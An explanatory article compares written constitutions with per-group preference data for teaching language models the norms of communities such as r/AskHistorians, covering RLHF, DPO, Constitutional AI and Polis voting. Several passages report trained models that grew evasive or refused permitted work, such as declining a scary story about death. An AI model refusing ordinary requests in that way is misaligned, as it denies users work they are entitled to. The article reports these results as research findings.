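# Written Principles or Per-Group Preference Data: How to Encode Community Norms in AI Models

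## Community norms and the two ways to teach them to a model

A community norm is a group's shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what is acceptable or valued. Norms vary between groups, so an answer that one online forum welcomes may break another's rules. Language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, serve people from many groups, but developers commonly train them towards a single standard for a good answer.

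Developers can teach a model a community's norms in two main ways. Members of the community can write principles that describe how the model should behave, and developers can train the model to follow them. Or developers can record which answers members prefer and train the model on that data, without anyone having to describe the norms. Researchers disagree about which method works better and whether a community has to choose between them.

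### What people do and what they approve of

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. Social pressure enforces these rules, and they can work even when no one has codified them, as with the distance people keep from each other in conversation. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri instead explains norms through expectations. In her account, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of her book *Norms in the Wild*, people prefer to follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and believe others think they ought to.

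Those two expectations can differ. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, called what most people do the descriptive norm and what most people approve of the injunctive norm, and showed in a hospital parking garage that people can follow the descriptive norm over the injunctive one. Visitors returning to their cars found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. When the experimenters had covered the floor with litter, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill on it, compared with 11% when the floor was clean. When an accomplice had just dropped a handbill in front of them, drawing their attention to the floor, the figures were 54% and 6% respectively. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same throughout, and only the evidence of what other people do had changed. Records of what people do can therefore teach a model different norms from records of what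 people approve of.

### Two history forums

Reddit is made up of user-run forums called subreddits, and it keeps records of both moderation and voting. Volunteer moderators write and enforce each forum's rules, and readers vote comments up or down. According to Reddit's own policy, the rules shape a community's culture explicitly and the votes shape it implicitly.

In *ComPO*, a study of how to fit language models to online communities, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) observe that the subreddits r/AskHistorians and r/History receive similar questions, but that r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with cited sources and r/History does not enforce such rules. The forums' own pages mostly support this. The r/AskHistorians moderators warn that they remove any answer that is not in-depth and comprehensive. The r/History moderators describe their forum as "somewhat more serious"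 than many others, but the first rules on their list cover civility, current politics, historical denialism and staying on topic, and they run a weekly thread for questions too short or silly to stand alone.

*I run the world's largest historical outreach project* (Gilbert, 2020), an interview and observation study of r/AskHistorians, reports that the written rule requires sources only "if asked" and that many members volunteer them anyway. Volunteering sources is therefore closer to a custom than to a written requirement like depth, though the forum's front page does encourage readers to upvote well-sourced answers.

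Gilbert also had access to the full log of one very popular thread, which illustrates Cialdini's distinction. Users left 723 comments, and 39 remained after moderation. A moderator who counted partway through found that 534 of 594 comments were asking or complaining about the removals. Anyone who inferred the forum's norms from what people posted that day would have got them backwards. In the forum's census, 91.6% of respondents thought the level of moderation was about right. Many of the posters were newcomers who had arrived from Reddit's front page, which also raises the question of who counts as a member.

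A tacit norm is one that members apply in practice but have not stated, and may be unable to state. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of online health communities, three coders read high- and low-scoring comments on 50 posts from five subreddits, guessed why readers had rewarded some and punished others, and agreed on a list of implicit norms. At least some tacit norms can therefore be put into sentences, but it is less clear whether all of them can. Psychologists disagree about whether people store norms as sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists rival proposals in which norms are held in models that guide skilled action, in learned maps of what an environment rewards, or in patterns of interaction that no individual mind represents. If one of those proposals is right, a member who writes down a norm is describing something that was not stored as a sentence,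 and may describe it poorly.

The boundary between written and tacit norms also moves over time. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) examined the rules of 2,281 subreddits between 2011 and 2023 and found that a community's size was the dominant predictor of new rules. r/AskHistorians fits the pattern. It had few rules when it opened in August 2011, and its moderators began developing them after links from larger forums brought in a wave of readers in March 2012.

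### What each method would record

If members of r/AskHistorians wrote principles for a model, they could take most of them from the subreddit's existing rules, which require original, in-depth and comprehensive answers, with primary and secondary sources when the user asks. A document or list of such principles is called a constitution. Anyone can read it and see what it requires. But the r/AskHistorians constitution would not cover giving sources without being asked unless a member thought to add that. Members of r/History would write a shorter document about courtesy and relevance, and might not mention depth.

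The alternative to written principles starts from preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt with a record of which one was preferred, and per-group preference data are preference pairs labelled with the community whose members made the choice. In an invented example, someone asks why Rome's western empire fell. Answer A runs to six paragraphs and discusses two scholarly books, while answer B is three friendly sentences and an anecdote. Members of r/AskHistorians would prefer A, and members of r/History might well prefer B. The data would record these choices but not the reasons for them. Length, citations, tone and accuracy are all possible reasons, and it takes many pairs to separate them.

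Kumar and colleagues built real data of this kind from Reddit votes, including 5,642 training pairs from r/AskHistorians and 15,022 from r/History. They discarded pairs in which a comment contained a web link, pairs in which a comment had been deleted or edited since posting, and pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. Each step is sensible on its own, but together they probably remove much of what makes r/AskHistorians distinctive, including linked sources, the quick remarks that moderators take down, and the contrast between an essay and a one-liner. The remaining pairs mostly record finer preferences among answers that survived moderation. When moderators strictly enforce a norm by removing comments that break it, the votes can contain almost no evidence of that norm.

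The moderators Gilbert interviewed had their own objections to votes as a measure of quality. Most voters lack the expertise to judge a historical answer, voting reflects the biases of the majority, and early comments collect more votes whatever their merit. One expert contributor described reaching a question a few hours late to find what he considered a "C-" answer with 30 or 40 upvotes, after which perhaps 8 or 10 people would see his own, better one. (Kumar and colleagues correct for timing by counting a comment as preferred only if it was posted later and still scored higher. The other two complaints stand.)

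Kumar and colleagues point out that forum voters, like most chatbot users, rarely explain themselves. But a forum answer has thousands of readers and a moderator, whereas an assistant's answer often has a single reader who may not belong to any identifiable community.

### From preferences to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability, $p(y \mid x)$, to each possible answer $y$ given a prompt $x$. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with a desired answer, and training makes that answer more probable. This teaches the model to imitate the examples but, unlike training on preference pairs, gives it no direct information about which of two plausible answers is better.

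One way to use them is to train a reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to score answers and whose scores then guide the training of another model. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that A is preferred to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

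where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs, a quantity close to zero when the preferred answer scores far higher and large when the scores are the wrong way round.

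In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model's scores are unreliable on text unlike anything in its training data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It trains the language model $p_\theta$ on the pairs themselves, alongside a frozen copy of the starting model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, by minimising

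$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(A \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(B \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

for each pair in which A was preferred. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a substitution. An answer's reward is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the model has made it than the frozen copy does. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Kumar and colleagues used, a model that has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B has a reward gap of about 0.14. That corresponds to a 53% chance that A is preferred, so training has a long way still to push.

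The same arithmetic shows the effect of pooled training, which combines everyone's preferences without recording which group each came from. Suppose, for illustration, that members of r/AskHistorians prefer the long, sourced answer 90% of the time and members of r/History prefer it 20% of the time. When rewards are fitted separately for each forum, the long answer leads by 2.2 in r/AskHistorians and trails by 1.4 in r/History. When the pairs are mixed in the proportions that Kumar and colleagues collected, the long answer wins only 39% of comparisons and trails by about 0.4. A model trained on that reward will lean towards the short answer everywhere, including in r/AskHistorians. More generally, the larger group prevails because it supplies more pairs. Community preference optimization remedies this by giving the model the community's name along with the prompt.

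Written principles can be used in the same training. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model applies the principles to make the preference judgments, called AI feedback, that people would otherwise make. The optimisation that follows can be identical, so much of the dispute between the two methods is about where the judgments come from.

### What a model serving many groups should aim for

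*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims for a model whose users disagree. Under Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of political ideas that the public finds acceptable, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it faithfully adopts the perspective it is asked to take. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

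Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, compares how three kinds of pluralistic model would answer whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model would present the cases for expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, and keeping current access. A steerable model told to prioritise people with limited mobility would reason from that priority. If the population splits 50, 30 and 20 per cent over the three positions, a distributional model's answers would split in the same proportions.

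Teaching a model one community's norms is mainly a matter of steerable pluralism. Someone writing for r/AskHistorians doesn't need a survey of how other forums would reply, or an answer that follows r/History's habits a fixed share of the time. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) makes the same connection for organisations with differing policies, and stresses that a faithful model adopts the policy itself rather than copying its surface features. For example, a model that appends a bibliography to a shallow answer has copied only the surface features of r/AskHistorians. Wu and Bodhwani add that a change in behaviour is weak evidence of success. A model given a forum's name may answer very differently without coming any closer to what the members want. Evaluators therefore need independent evidence from the members to compare the model's answers with.

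The other two aims still matter, because members of a community also disagree with each other. Kumar and colleagues had to treat each subreddit's members as sharing one set of preferences, since Reddit publishes vote totals and not individual votes. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe, and that someone has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt. Both problems arise whether a community provides written principles or preference data.

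Advocates of written principles hold that a community should state what it wants in words that its members can read, dispute and amend. Advocates of per-group preference data reply that members cannot put much of what they value into words, and that their choices are a better guide to it. Others would use both, with principles for whatever the community can state and examples of members' choices or past decisions for cases the principles don't settle.

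## The case for written principles: how a constitution trains a model

Advocates of written principles usually argue that a short text can cover far more situations than people could label by hand, and that if the text gives reasons for its rules, a model can apply those reasons to cases its writers never considered. They also argue that when a community changes its mind, it can edit a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new preferences. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced the method, adds that developers cannot avoid choosing some principles for a general AI system, "even if they remain hidden or implicit". Writing the principles down at least lets other people see them.

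Bai and colleagues wanted a harmless assistant that would explain its refusals, so they wrote 16 principles about harm. Their method has two stages. They did not try to teach a model any community's norms, so the history-forum example used for both stages below is an invented adaptation of their method.

### Drafting, criticising and revising

The first stage starts with a model that already follows instructions. Bai and colleagues gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommended an app for it. They then told the model to identify what was harmful in its draft, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Next, they told it to rewrite the answer without the harm, and the new version advised the user against hacking. Each principle consists of a pair of instructions,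 one to criticise the draft and one to revise it.

For r/AskHistorians, the prompts would be history questions. A principle might require the model to identify where its answer is superficial or unsupported, then rewrite it with more depth and evidence. Suppose the question is again why Rome's western empire fell. The model drafts three friendly sentences, writing that barbarians overran the empire in 476, that its army had gone soft, and that the emperor Honorius was so out of touch that when a messenger told him Rome had perished, he thought the man meant his pet chicken. The model then criticizes the draft for giving no evidence for these causes, and notes that the chicken story is about the sack of Rome in 410 and comes from Procopius, who wrote more than a century later. In its revision, the model removes the story and explains that the western army depended on taxes from North Africa,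 where the Vandals captured Carthage in 439. It also contrasts Peter Heather, a historian who stresses outside pressure on the empire, with Guy Halsall, who stresses its internal politics.

Bai and colleagues ran this cycle four times on each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller improvements. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, about stealing from a grocery store, the model's fourth criticism was that a frank mention of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the user had not mentioned children. The rewritten answer no longer told the user that theft is against the law. For large models, revising without a criticism first made no noticeable difference to harmlessness scores.

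A model's poor criticism of its own draft would probably matter more on a history forum. A model can make an answer safer even if it misdiagnoses the problem, but if it cites a book that doesn't exist when asked for evidence, it makes the answer worse, and the revision may look more scholarly than the draft.

The stage ends with fine-tuning, in which the developers train a fresh copy of the model on the original prompts paired with their revised answers, leaving out the criticisms and the principles. The new model learns to write something like the revised answer on its first attempt. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. They mixed in answers to 135,296 ordinary requests so that the model would stay helpful.

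### Turning a principle into a reward

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A judge model reads the prompt, both answers and one principle drawn at random, then decides which answer satisfies the principle better. One of Bai and colleagues' principles was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. A principle for r/AskHistorians might be to choose the answer that explains the history in more depth and supports its claims better. Here, answer A is the long account of taxes and historians, and answer B is the one with the chicken.

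The developers record how confident the judge is as well as which answer it prefers. They read off the probabilities that the judge gives to "A" and "B" as its next word and rescale them to add up to one. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.72 and "B" 0.08, with the remainder spread over other words, the label for A is $0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9$. The reward model then trains on these labels by minimising

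$$-q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1 - q) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where $q$ is the label for A. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the judge's uncertainty left in. It is lowest when $r_A - r_B = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 2.2 for a label of 0.9. Forum members who chose A 90% of the time would have produced the same gap. The rest of the training is the same as in RLHF. When a user later asks why the Bronze Age palaces collapsed, the model should answer in depth without anyone showing it the principle.

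Bai and colleagues got much better results from these graded labels, which keep the judge's uncertainty, than from labels of 0 and 1. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the gap wider. A related problem arose when the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, because it became almost certain of every choice. They therefore forced its labels into the range from 40% to 60%, which limits the target gap to about 0.4. Without the limit, the trained model gave more extreme answers.

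When principles are drawn at random, those that don't bear on a question weaken the effect of those that do. Suppose a forum's constitution has four principles, on depth, evidence, courtesy and relevance. The judge assigns answer A a 90% probability of being better than answer B on depth and evidence, and 50% on courtesy and relevance. Over many similar pairs the average label is 0.7, and the gap between A and B in log-odds shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness of revised answers, but many of their 16 principles restated the same idea. A forum's rules cover different subjects, so its developers would probably have to match principles to prompts or give some of them more weight.

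### What the first experiment tested

Bai and colleagues first tested whether a model could judge answers. They wrote or collected 438 pairs of answers and recorded how often different models picked the more helpful, honest and harmless one. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When it reasoned step by step, it came close to matching reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preferences. Judging a history answer also requires knowing whether the cited book supports the claim.

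Paid raters then talked with the finished models and chose between their answers. They found the constitution-trained model more harmless than one trained on human judgments of harm, and it almost never gave evasive replies. The comparison was not quite even, because the people who supplied the older preference data had tended to reward evasive answers, whereas the raters in the final test had instructions to prefer an answer that explained its objection. The older data therefore reflected a standard that the developers had since abandoned. That weakens the result as evidence that AI feedback is better than human feedback, but it illustrates the third claim for written principles. The developers would have had to collect the older data again to correct it, while they could correct the constitution just by rewriting it.

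When the researchers trained the model for too long, it became harsh or padded its answers with reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They reworded some principles in the constitution to discourage overreaction, and by their own informal reading the answers improved.

However, the constitution covered only part of the model's behaviour. The reward model learned about harm from 182,831 AI judgments and about helpfulness from 135,296 human judgments. The quality of an answer about Rome is closer to helpfulness than to harm, so the original experiment used ordinary preference data for the part that matters most to a history forum. Bai and colleagues expected that written principles could eventually replace the human judgments too, and that the same method could change a model's tone, style or personality, but they tested neither idea. They also recommended that a wider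 group of people redevelop the principles and adapt them to where and why a model is used. Anthropic later tried the first of these recommendations in Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment with principles from members of the public.

### One broad principle or many specific ones

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) bears on how short a constitution can be. It compared a constitution aimed at particular faults with one that said little more than "do what's best for humanity". The specific constitution had four principles for each of five desires a model might express: for power, self-preservation, self-replication, risk, or an identity of its own. The broad one had nine principles, but they were mostly different wordings of one idea, such as a preference for the answer that someone who deeply loves humanity would choose.

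The most informative part of the design was a pair of reward models trained on the same questions and pairs of answers. Only the judge's principles differed, so any difference between the reward models came from the wording of those principles. Kundu and colleagues tested both models on nine sets of roughly 1,000 questions. Each question had a harmless answer and a risky one, and they counted how often each model scored the harmless answer higher.

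The specific principles did somewhat better on average, though the broad principle came close on several traits. The broad principle did worst on the desire for an identity, where the judge using it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the connection between this trait and the good of humanity is too tenuous for the judge to work out. Many community norms are similarly hard to infer from general goodwill. A reader could infer that a history answer should be accurate, but not that r/History wants short questions in a weekly thread.

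The broad principle did better on faults that neither constitution named. Kundu and colleagues tested the reward models on 500 pairs of answers where four raters had agreed which was less harmful. The reward models based on the broad principle beat the one based on specific principles, and the broad-principle version trained on a wider range of questions also beat a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harm. Specific principles gave more control over the faults they described, and Kundu and colleagues conclude that developers should use both kinds.

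The broad principle worked only with the largest model Kundu and colleagues trained, which had 175 billion parameters, and not with one that had 52 billion. Today's leading models are far more capable than either, so this limit probably matters little now. Two other findings may matter more to communities. An assistant trained on the broad principle alone, without human judgments of helpfulness, grew evasive after about 250 training steps. The assistants trained on the broad principle also became neutral on almost every question about opinions, beliefs or personality. When one was asked whether it would say that a country should welcome immigrants, it replied that people should decide such issues. This neutrality is defensible in a general assistant, but a community that wanted a model to share its outlook would need to say more in its constitution.

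Kundu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model has to interpret a broad principle for itself. They expect its interpretation to reflect the text it first learned from, and to vary with language and era. A constitution whose only principle was "give good answers about history" would thus train a model for r/AskHistorians to give the kind of answer that counts as good in most of that text, which may well be short and friendly.

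Lawyers know this problem from statutes. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares a language model to a judge whose decisions gradually give a rule its full meaning. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that rule-makers cannot settle future cases in advance because they don't know what cases will arise and have not fully decided what they would want in them.

Developers can also shorten a list by removing principles that add little. *C3AI* (2025) describes a statistical procedure that reduced 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15, and an experiment that trained a model on the shorter list. Four of the 15 concern cultural sensitivity, for example towards a person's background or traditions. Training on such principles teaches a model one careful standard of courtesy towards all cultures rather than the standard of any particular culture. The conversations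 used to select the principles came from a dataset about harm.

### Training a model to reason about the text

The original method trains a model on data shaped by a constitution, but it doesn't require the model to learn the text itself. In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which also teaches the model the text. It depends on reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer.

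The developers first give such a model a prompt together with the relevant part of a written specification. The model reasons about how the specification applies, then answers. A judge model that also has the specification discards poor examples. The developers then remove the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining questions, reasoning and answers, so it has to recall the text to reproduce the reasoning. In a second stage, the judge scores new answers against the specification, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.

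When a user asks about Rome, a model trained this way on the rules of r/AskHistorians might recall that answers must be in-depth and comprehensive, and reason that an anecdote would not be enough. If another user asks only what year Honorius died, the model might recall the same rule and have to decide whether the date needs a long explanation. A model trained with the original method would handle the second question based on its resemblance to earlier examples. Deliberative alignment lets the model reason about the rule's purpose, although that reasoning can also lead to the wrong conclusion.

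Guan and colleagues focused on safety policies, such as when to refuse a dangerous request, not on the customs of particular groups. OpenAI itself says the technique helps but is not a complete solution, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained this way back to the base model.

### Documents that give reasons

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. One of the main reasons, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), was that Claude struggled to apply its guidelines to new situations. The new constitution is much longer. Simon Willison's blog post *Claude's new constitution* (2026) puts it at over 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026),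 stresses that the document explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them.

Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank answers, two uses that roughly correspond to the two stages of the 2022 method. In the preface to *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic describes the text as the final authority on Claude's character and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Anthropic wrote the document primarily for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility for human readers.

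The forum example shows why reasons might help. A model trained on the r/AskHistorians rule about sources alone would wait for someone to ask for sources, although many members volunteer them. If the constitution added that sources matter because readers need to check claims and find out more, the model might offer sources for a disputed claim without being asked, following the members' unwritten custom. If this works reliably, it answers part of the objection that principles cannot capture tacit norms. But the same reason might also lead a model to attach a reading list to every reply, even where members would find it pedantic.

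Kundu and colleagues' experiment does not settle whether explaining rules helps, because their broad principle gave no reasons. A direct test would train two models on the same rules, one with explanations and one without, and compare them on cases the rules don't mention. Anthropic has long experience with constitutions, and its change of approach suggests that it found bare instructions inadequate, but this is weaker evidence than such an experiment would provide.

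OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation". It sets out the behaviour OpenAI wants and is written mainly for human readers. OpenAI trains models to follow it and evaluates them against it, but uses different training techniques for different kinds of behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents test scenarios for measuring how well models follow the Spec. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, but notes that it judged older models partly by rules written after it trained them.

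OpenAI also explains why it doesn't rely on one broad principle. Some detailed rules exist only because earlier models needed them. For instance, the Spec used to advise models to show their working on hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this anyway. Other rules record a choice between values, such as how to balance warmth against frankness, and a model can't work out from intelligence alone which choice its users would accept. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make these choices itself, and people would have nothing specific to argue about. Most community norms seem to be choices between values. A brilliant historian could write well for either r/AskHistorians or r/History, but would still have to find out what kind of answer each forum's members wanted.

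### Changing the text and changing the model

A developer can revise a written standard quickly, as OpenAI has done with its Model Spec. In August 2026, OpenAI removed guidance meant for models that predate reasoning and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). On 29 October it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This moves OpenAI some way towards Anthropic's approach, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism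 is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach models or readers what to do in hard cases.

Editing a constitution changes the standard, but a trained model does not change until someone retrains it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the October revision and that the company is exploring new training methods to close the gap. OpenAI had said in March that it usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. A community can avoid the wait by putting its constitution in the prompt, but it then depends on how well the model follows instructions.

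### Where a community's norms would fit

Both companies write their principles for models that serve everyone. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. OpenAI allows for variation by giving its rules different levels of authority. Nobody outside the company can override its hard rules, which are mostly about serious harm. Defaults rank below these and apply until a developer or user asks for something else. Tone and style are the easiest defaults to change, because the model can infer a preference from context. The defaults on truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction.

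A history forum that built an assistant on an OpenAI model would therefore write its norms as developer instructions. It could ask for long, sourced answers or brief, friendly ones without changing the Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in the October revision OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a default of following relevant social norms. Under that default, a model should respect the norms of r/AskHistorians, but the default doesn't specify them. The model must have learned them in training, infer them from the conversation, or get them from instructions that a community member has written.

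The experiments give only indirect evidence about how well such instructions, or training on them, would work. Bai and colleagues tested harmlessness, Kundu and colleagues tested harmlessness and general character, and neither asked members of a community whether a model had learned their norms. Harm is well suited to written principles because people have written a great deal about it and broadly agree that a model should not help a burglar, so a short principle can rely on what the model already knows. A small forum's customs may appear in very little of the model's training text, and may contradict habits it learned from the rest. Principles for the forum would have to spell out more, and some of that is hard to put into words. OpenAI includes sample answers in the Model Spec partly because tone and style "can be difficult to convey in prose".

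## How a community can write its own principles

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of the principles described so far. A community that wants to write its own needs a way for members to propose principles and a rule for deciding which to keep. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested one such procedure. The researchers came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works to give the public a say in AI. In 2023 they asked about 1,000 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules.

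### Collecting the statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 people who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the company's tools did not track it. They also accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this screening had attracted more spam. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But reading about and discussing generative AI is a stricter test than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in AI.

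Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on, but do not debate each other. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples of usable ones, and each person had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

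### Scoring support in every opinion group

If a simple majority chose the principles, the largest faction could decide all of them. Polis offers an alternative called group-aware consensus, which scores proposed principles higher when they have support in every opinion group. To find the groups, the software places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into clusters.

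The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the calculation. The score of a statement $s$ is

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}$$

where $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with the statement, $N_g$ is the number who voted on it, and the symbol $\prod$ means that the fractions for all the groups are multiplied together. Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group would agree. The added 1 and 2 set that estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and stop the first few votes from swinging it too far.

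Suppose a history forum has 100 readers in group A and 20 expert contributors in group B. Under principle 1, answers should be short enough to read in a minute. Under principle 2, they should cite sources for disputed claims.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 1 | 80 of 100 | 10 of 20 | 90 of 120 | 81/102 × 11/22 ≈ 0.40 |
| Principle 2 | 70 of 100 | 15 of 20 | 85 of 120 | 71/102 × 16/22 ≈ 0.51 |

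Principle 2 wins, although principle 1 has five more supporters. Compared with principle 1, it gains five votes among the 20 experts and loses ten among the 100 readers, but the gain affects the score more than the loss. A small group that unites against a statement can therefore keep the statement's score low even if everyone else supports it, as the metric's designers intended.

Polis found two opinion groups among the American participants, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.723. To pass, a statement needed about 85% agreement in both groups, or 72% in one and unanimity in the other. Neither principle in the forum example would have passed.

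*Community by Design* (2025) describes group-aware consensus as a "largely ad hoc" way to pursue a crucial goal, and *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how it can go wrong. A group of 70 people and a group of 30 vote on two statements, and each statement gets 60 supporters. One statement has 60% support in both groups, so it scores 0.36 (leaving out the added 1 and 2). The other has the support of all 30 people in the small group but only 30 of the 70 in the large one, yet it scores 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its support in the least favourable group, which would rank the evenly supported statement first.

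Blair and colleagues object mainly that both platforms rely on a single division into groups. Members of a forum might split by expertise over sources and by age over jokes, and a single division may miss one of these splits. To score a statement, they propose dividing the participants again for each of the other statements, into those who approved of it and those who didn't, and averaging the results. In their experiments, scores of this kind also held up better than Polis's when votes were missing. That matters because the average participant in the American experiment voted on fewer than one in seven of the 275 statements.

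### From statements to a constitution

The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that training would be more likely to work. The cut-off did not reflect a view about how much agreement a principle ought to have. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, merged those that overlapped, and reworded each one as an instruction to a judge model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several people split and merged the statements independently, then settled their differences by consensus.

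The finished document, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, has 75 principles, compared with 58 in the constitution Anthropic wrote itself. Roughly half of the concepts appear in both. The public version puts more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

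Merging duplicates also affected how much each idea counted. Anthropic's constitution used the word "harmless" six times, so a judge drawing principles at random would often draw one about harm. The researchers removed most repetition from the public version because they did not want an idea to count for more just because several people had submitted it. But participants had no way to mark a principle as especially important, so "least scary" counted about as much as "as truthful as possible".

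### How the trained model behaved

The researchers used Constitutional AI to train two models that differed only in their constitutions. They then tested both for social bias, using questions that the context does not answer to see whether the models fell back on stereotypes. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The two models scored almost the same in language understanding (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and in school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness. Raters slightly favoured Anthropic's model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

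These results show that a constitution from the public need not make a model less capable, but not that the model did what the participants wanted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles, and their best evidence is a set of sample answers. The public model explained the evidence for the moon landing when asked whether it was faked, which fits its constitution's emphasis on facts, while the other model declined to take a view. But the public model also refused to write a very scary story about death, apparently because of the principle about being "least scary". The people who voted for that principle were probably thinking of menacing machines, not scary fiction. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour in future, which might expose such misunderstandings before training.

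The public model's answers to opinion survey questions were also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political views than the other model's, across every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model refused to give an opinion more often, in keeping with its principles on impartiality. People can want a model to behave in a way that makes it sound less like them, and they can ask for that behavior directly in a written principle.

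### What a national sample cannot show about a local community

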